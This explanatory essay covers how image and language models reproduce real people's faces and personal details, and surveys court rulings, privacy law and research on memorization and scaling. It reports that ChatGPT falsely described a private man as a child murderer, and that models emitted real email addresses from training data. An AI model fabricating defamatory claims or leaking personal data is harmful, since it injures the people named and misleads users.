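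Accounts differ on what the court concluded from the failed demonstration. Zhao Zhanling, a researcher at the China University of Political Science and Law, told 周 that the court inferred an intention to infringe. The judge gave a narrower explanation in *Beijing Internet Court sides with actress in AI dispute* (Cao, 2026), saying that the producer's inability to reproduce its process left its claims unsupported.

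The narrower conclusion fits the technical evidence better. An honest producer might fail to recreate a face because it did not save the seed or the service had since updated its model. But only the producer could have kept those records, so it is reasonable for a defence that depends on them to fail without them. Recreating the face would also have been limited evidence, since the prompt "pretty journalist" might lead a model to reproduce a famous actress it had memorized.

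The ruling depended mainly on whether people recognised the actress. The court held that a generated face need not be identical to the real one, and it relied on comments by many viewers who had identified her. In another face-swapping case that 法治日报 describes, the same court said that recognition by a particular group is enough, so a private person could in principle rely on being recognised by colleagues or neighbours.

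A friend's recognition would be hard to weigh as evidence. Friends accept a wider range of images as showing the person than strangers do, and they usually hear about the suspected likeness before they see the picture. A fairer test would show them several similar-looking characters without saying whom they might recognise. Even then, recognition would show that the picture is a likeness, but not where the likeness came from.

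### What language models say about private people

A language model given an unfamiliar name can invent a biography, much as an image model invents a face. In March 2025, noyb, an Austrian privacy group, complained to Norway's data-protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. According to noyb, ChatGPT had answered a question about who he was by saying that he had murdered two of his children and tried to murder a third. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) argues that OpenAI violated the accuracy requirement for personal data in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The group wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model to eliminate inaccurate results.

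ChatGPT displays a warning that it can make mistakes. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations*, a noyb representative says this is not enough, arguing that a company cannot spread false information and then add a small note that it may be untrue. Ireland's regulator had taken over the complaint as lead authority by June 2025, and noyb still listed it as pending 20 months after filing.

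One false answer is good evidence of harm but weak evidence of what the model learned. A tester could turn off web search, so that the model couldn't draw on text it found while answering, and ask about Holmen a hundred times, then about a hundred similar invented names. If murder stories appeared about equally often for both, the model would be fabricating from general patterns. If the same story kept appearing only for Holmen, something in the training data, perhaps a report about someone else, had probably linked his name to it.

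A true statement about a person does not prove that the model memorized it. If a third of the people with a certain surname live in one county, a model that always names that county for people with that surname will be right a third of the time without having learned anything about any of them. Under Feldman's definition, such answers would not count as memorization.

Hong and colleagues cite research in which attackers extracted real personal details from ChatGPT's training data, and other work suggesting that deleting some personal details from a dataset can lead a model to memorize others that remain. The experiments with invented biographies suggest that if someone's only trace online is a single much-copied profile, a model might fail to identify them by name but could still complete the profile from its opening words. A test that only asks who the person is would miss this memorized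 text.

### How the law treats models and likenesses

Under the GDPR, personal data is any information relating to an identifiable person, even if it is already public. Hong and colleagues conclude that CommonPool plainly contains such data. California law exempts some information that people have made public themselves, but the researchers argue that this exemption does not cover the whole dataset.

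It is harder to tell whether a trained model also contains personal data, because its parameters are not a list of files. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, said in Opinion 28/2024 that regulators should decide case by case. Under the opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data about people in its training data is insignificant, whether through deliberate extraction or ordinary queries. In assessing that likelihood, regulators should consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

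The legal answer therefore depends on the evidence that extraction tests produce. A model that draws hundreds of celebrities from their names would have difficulty passing. For private people, a developer might cite tests that recovered nothing, but those tests usually start with the most duplicated items and can easily miss a photograph that appears only once. A chance resemblance would not count as extraction, because the face did not come from the person's data.

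Courts have reached different conclusions in copyright cases about whether a model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025, a Munich court held in *GEMA v OpenAI* that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, which simple prompts could reproduce. The same month, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not store the images it was trained on. The cases involved different models, works and laws, and neither court decided whether a model contains personal data.

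The Holmen complaint concerns the accuracy of what ChatGPT produces, so it does not depend on that question. A false statement about a named person can break an accuracy rule even if the model has learned nothing about them.

Chinese law also treats training and output separately. In September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued guidance to lower courts (最高人民法院, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》*, 2026). Training on lawfully public personal information is generally not an infringement if it stays within reasonable limits and the person has not clearly refused, but uses with a major effect on the person require consent. Publishing an AI-generated figure that people can identify as a real person infringes that person's rights if they have not consented, unless another law allows it. A provider becomes liable for false statements that its model generates by itself if it fails to act promptly after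 the person sends a notice with initial evidence and proof of identity.

None of these rules requires a complainant to show that a model memorized anything. That helps people with a recognisable likeness, but does little for those who want to know how a model came to produce their face. In copyright disputes, a developer that denies infringement must give evidence about its training data and process (刘, 2026, *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*). A similar duty in likeness cases would give people such as Qihai a way to test their suspicions.

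Legal scholars also disagree about how recognisable a likeness must be. Ruan (2026), in *Determining Identifiability of Portraits in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, criticises weighing all the circumstances because it gives judges too much discretion. Ruan proposes different standards for protecting a person's dignity, identity and commercial interests. A face that blends many people's features may fail any of these standards, even if every feature came from a real photograph.

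People whose likeness is not recognisable may still have a claim over the use of their data. In June 2024, the Beijing Internet Court ruled on a face-swapping app that had used videos of two models. Global Times reports that the court found no infringement of their portrait rights but found that the app had infringed their rights over personal information. The models could show that the app had used their footage, but people who find a double of themselves in an AI drama usually lack such evidence.

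## Whether larger models will reproduce more people

A larger model can usually store more about people who appear rarely in its training data. But when developers make a model larger, they usually also collect more data, sometimes make more passes over it, and improve how their products use photographs and recordings from users. After some of these changes, a model can reproduce more people by name but copies fewer photographs.

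| What grows | People the model can reproduce from a name | Exact copies of training items |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | More | More |
| Different pictures of each person | More | Fewer |
| Pictures of other things | Fewer, if capacity is short | Fewer |
| Passes over the same data | Probably more | More |
| Ability to use supplied samples | No change, though users can reproduce almost anyone from a sample | No change |

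The evidence for the last column is stronger. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) reports, as Bonnaire and colleagues did for faces, that copying starts sooner in larger diffusion models and later with larger datasets. *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025) found the same pattern in models that generate 3D objects. Researchers do not seem to have trained image models of several sizes on the same captioned photographs and counted the people each can draw by name, so the evidence for the middle column comes mostly from language models.

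The number of passes matters because this delay is proportional to the size of the dataset, a relationship that *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) found even in diffusion models that generate text. If copying starts after c training steps per item in the dataset, and each step uses b items, a model makes c × b passes over the data before it starts to copy, whatever the size of the dataset. Doubling both the dataset and the length of training therefore gives no extra protection against copying.

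### How exact copying grows with model size

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, gave models the beginning of a passage from their training data and checked whether they reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. The main test used four GPT-Neo models with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. In a sample with many repeated passages, each tenfold increase in size added 19 percentage points:

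percentage completed ≈ constant + 19 × log₁₀(parameters)

Better guessing does not explain this, because a GPT-Neo model completed 40% of the passages, while GPT-2, which is similar in size but was trained on different text, completed only about 6%.

By this formula, the largest model should complete about 32 percentage points more than the smallest. But in a random sample of 1,000-token passages, the largest completed 7% and the smallest 4%. Size therefore seems to matter most for text that occurs many times.

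The trend also doesn't carry over from one family of models to another. The OPT models were trained on a deduplicated dataset that only partly overlapped with GPT-Neo's. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters completed fewer of the test passages than the smallest GPT-Neo model. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to careful data preparation or to the different data.

Model size can have an uneven effect on the reproduction of personal details. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) counted the real email addresses produced by four Pythia models that differ only in size.

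| Parameters | Real email addresses per run |
|---|---|
| 70 million | 1 |
| 160 million | 6 |
| 410 million | 88 |
| 1.4 billion | 263 |

A model with 1.4 billion parameters produced about 40 times as many addresses as one with 160 million, roughly a ninth of its size. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) also found that larger models completed email addresses more accurately, but their accuracy on phone numbers was unrelated to size. A trend for one kind of personal information is therefore a poor guide to the trend for another, and a worse guide to whether larger models will reproduce faces better.

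*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured total storage by training models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. With real text, models memorized more about each passage when they were larger and less when the dataset was larger. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) also found that capacity grew in proportion to model size, but at only about 0.8 bits per parameter when models memorized random labels, so the exact figure depends on the task.

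Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity per token is:

8 billion × 3.6 / 15 trillion ≈ 0.002 bits

Such a model can memorize almost nothing about the average passage, but its total capacity of 28.8 billion bits could hold about 600 million of the invented biographies described earlier, at 47.6 bits each. Most people are missing from a model because they appear too rarely relative to everything else in the data, not because its total capacity is too small.

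### What larger models know about obscure subjects

A model has learned about a person only if it can answer questions about them, not just repeat a passage. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were 10,000. The researchers then trained a smaller model with and without the documents relevant to certain questions. Removing the documents greatly reduced accuracy on questions that originally had many of them, which is good evidence that they caused the difference.

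For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Kandpal and colleagues calculated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy. That is almost six million times the size of the largest model they tested, so the figure is better read as a sign of how slowly models learn rare facts as they grow than as a forecast.

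Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined size and frequency in one formula. They asked 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the works existed, matched the details given and were relevant. The result was a score between 0 and 1:

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

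Here P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. For a topic with 10,000 works, the formula gives a score of 0.13 for a model with 10 billion parameters, 0.40 for one with 100 billion and 0.75 for one with a trillion. It explains about 60% of the variation in scores. Larger models also recalled less prominent works. The median paper recalled correctly had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

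The rarest topic, preventing rural children from dropping out of school, had 32 works. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters scored 0.43 on it, and Smith and colleagues estimate that a score of 0.90 would take about 50 trillion parameters. The formula does not apply directly to people, because more papers on a topic mostly add new facts, whereas more photographs of a person repeat the same face.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested knowledge of people more directly. Of its 1,400 questions, 345 give a computer scientist's name and ask for the person's field and a paper, system, institution or co-author connected with them. Across 93 models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, a tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the overall score. Newer models scored no better than older ones of the same size, although they were much better at reasoning. This suggests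 that better training methods do little to increase the number of obscure people a language model can answer questions about.

On average, models recognised 7% of researchers with fewer than 100 citations and 59% of those with at least 10,000. Citations and a related index explained only about a third of the variation in recognition. Models recognised people associated with widely used software much more often than their citations would predict, probably because tutorials and documentation repeat their names.

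After allowing for citations, Li found a recognition rate of 23% for researchers with common East Asian names and 45% for those with uniquely spelled names. Part of this difference may be an error, because the citation database sometimes combines people with the same name, which would make a little-known researcher with a common name seem prominent. A shared name probably also makes it harder for a model to link the facts to one person.

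Small percentage gains can still add many people. Li sorted the questions into seven groups according to which of six reference models could answer them. A tenfold increase in size added 30 percentage points in the fourth group but only 2 in the seventh, whose questions none of the six could answer. The sorting partly produces this pattern. Even so, if 1,000 people were about as well known as the subjects of the fourth group and 100,000 were as obscure as those of the seventh, the 30-point gain would add 300 people and the 2-point gain would add 2,000.

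Refusals can hide such gains. Claude Opus's score fell from 73.5% with version 4.6 to 61.9% with version 4.8, which Li attributes mostly to more frequent refusals rather than lost knowledge.

These results make it likely that larger image models can learn more faces, other things being equal. But models usually differ in more than size. Flux, for example, is larger than SDXL but draws real people less faithfully.

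### What the celebrity thresholds show

Verma and colleagues estimated imitation thresholds for celebrities in models trained on datasets of three sizes. Dividing each threshold by the size of its dataset gives the threshold as a share of the data.

| Model | Image–caption pairs | Threshold in images | Threshold per million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model | 400 million | 626 | 1.57 |
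| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.3 billion | 371 | 0.16 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 5.85 billion | 617 | 0.11 |

The share falls about fifteenfold because the dataset grew almost fifteenfold, while the first and last thresholds are nearly the same. Any fixed number of images would make up a similarly shrinking share of the dataset.

Taken at face value, the figures suggest that a model needs a fixed number of pictures of a person, however large the rest of the dataset is. The experiments with invented biographies suggest instead that the person's share of the data matters. Three thresholds are not enough to tell which is right, because the model and its text encoder changed along with the data. The largest dataset also includes captions in every language, while the middle one has only English captions.

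The estimates are also imprecise. Converting their standard errors as before gives spreads of about 95, 30 and 160 images. The dataset sizes are also uncertain measures of how many images each model learned from. The researchers who extracted photographs from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a close relative of version 1.5, put its training set at 160 million images, not 2.3 billion. Verma and colleagues say they cannot know in advance how the thresholds would carry over to larger models or datasets.

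### A worked forecast

A forecast needs to know how many people have enough pictures, as well as how many pictures are enough. The following illustration assumes that the number of people with more than T images falls as a power of T, and that everyone's count grows in proportion to the dataset. The number of people above the threshold is then:

people = K × (D / T)ᵃ

D is the number of image–caption pairs, T is the threshold, and K is a constant that cancels out in comparisons. The exponent a describes how quickly the number of people falls as the required number of images rises. If a is 1, half as many people have more than 200 images as have more than 100.

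Suppose 10,000 people have more than 371 images in the dataset of 2.3 billion. In the dataset of 5.85 billion, the threshold is 617. Someone who just reaches it there would have had about 243 images in the smaller dataset:

617 × 2.3 / 5.85 ≈ 243

If a is 1, the number of people with more than 243 images in the smaller dataset is 10,000 × 371 / 243, or about 15,300. The larger dataset would therefore make about 1.5 times as many people reproducible, even though the threshold rose.

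Other exponents give different answers:

| Exponent a | Increase from 2.3 to 5.85 billion pairs | Increase from 400 million to 5.85 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 times | 3.9 times |
| 0.8 | 1.4 times | 8.7 times |
| 1 | 1.5 times | 15 times |
| 1.5 | 1.9 times | 57 times |
| 2 | 2.3 times | 220 times |

The exponent hardly matters for the smaller increase but changes the larger one more than fiftyfold. Nobody seems to have measured it for named photographs of people. Smith and colleagues found that the frequency of scholarly concepts falls with rank k as about 1/k^1.23, which makes a about 0.8 (1/1.23), but people may follow a different pattern. We also can't estimate the exponent from the celebrities that Verma and colleagues counted, because the researchers chose them to cover a wide range of counts, not to represent the population.

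Uncertainty about the threshold also affects the estimates. When a is 1, moving the last threshold up or down by its spread of 160 images changes the smaller increase from 1.5 times to as little as 1.2 times or as much as 2.1 times.

The assumption that everyone's picture count grows equally is also doubtful. Kandpal and colleagues compared five text datasets and found that the same questions tended to have many relevant documents in each, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. This suggests that people's order by number of pictures would stay much the same in a larger collection, but famous people could still gain far more pictures than everyone else.

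Larger models could reproduce more people despite attribution decay, because a model can learn more people even as each person's pictures have less effect on its typical output.

### What could break the forecast

If someone has 600 copies of one portrait, removing duplicates would leave a single image, so a forecast based on raw counts would be wrong about that person. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, removing repeated text cut exact copying from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages that had occurred fewer than 35 times. It didn't help with the most repeated passages, perhaps because some near-copies remained. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found that some copying can also occur without duplicates.

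Deleting names from captions, or rewriting captions without them, could make a dataset's total size almost irrelevant to how many people a model can reproduce. If a dataset doubled in size while the number of pictures with names in their captions fell by 90%, the formula above would wrongly predict more reproducible people. D should therefore count only the pictures whose captions include names.

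Synthetic data could make a model better or worse at reproducing real people. Suppose a developer uses an existing model to generate captioned portraits and trains the next model on them. Portraits of a celebrity would add pictures with roughly the right face. Portraits of someone the first model never learned would show an invented face, and the second model might learn to associate that face with the person's name, making the likeness worse even though more training images carried the name.

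Web search during generation would make what a system can produce depend less on its training data. When Kandpal and colleagues gave language models the Wikipedia passage that contained each answer, accuracy rose most on rare subjects. The models also stopped doing badly on rare subjects when an ordinary search program chose three paragraphs for them, although the program found the right text slightly less often for those subjects. If an image system could look up a photograph of the person named in a prompt, one correctly labelled picture might be enough to reproduce that person.

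If models get better at copying from supplied samples, the forecast of how many people they can reproduce by name would remain correct but become less useful. The forecast might be 15,000 people, when anyone with a clear photograph online could be the subject of a convincing picture. For people who are not famous, progress in copying from samples probably matters more than the size of the next model.

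### How a developer could test a prediction

Researchers have already made some accurate predictions about memorization. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula for how well an attacker can tell whether a passage was in a model's training data, then used it to choose dataset sizes for new models. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, they predicted scores of 55%, 75% and 95%, where guessing would score 50%, and measured 54.6%, 71.1% and 95.9%. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) reports accurate predictions of memorization in image models for a new model size and dataset size. Those models did not take text prompts, so the method would need changes before it could predict likenesses of people requested by name.

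To predict how many people a model can reproduce, a developer would first have to count the pictures of people whose names were drawn at random from the training data, not from a list of celebrities. The count should leave out duplicates and pictures that don't clearly show the person, and include pictures labeled with other spellings of the name. The developer could publish how many people fall into each range of counts without naming them.

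The next step would be to train models of several sizes on the same data, with the same text encoder and number of training passes, and then vary the amount of data separately. Otherwise the results would have the same problem as the three thresholds. For each person, testers could request new scenes using the real name and an altered one, as Alper and colleagues did, and have people who know the face check some of the results. The testers would need to turn off filters and web search, or at least report refusals separately.

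The prediction should come before the largest model is tested, and it should be precise enough to fail. For example, a developer might predict that a model ten times larger will reproduce 40% of people with 100 to 200 named pictures, up from 20%. If the test covers 400 such people, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 400) ≈ 0.05

A result of 38% would support the prediction, while 25% would refute it. The largest samples should come from the ranges with few pictures, because these contain the most people and the earlier models provide the least evidence about them.
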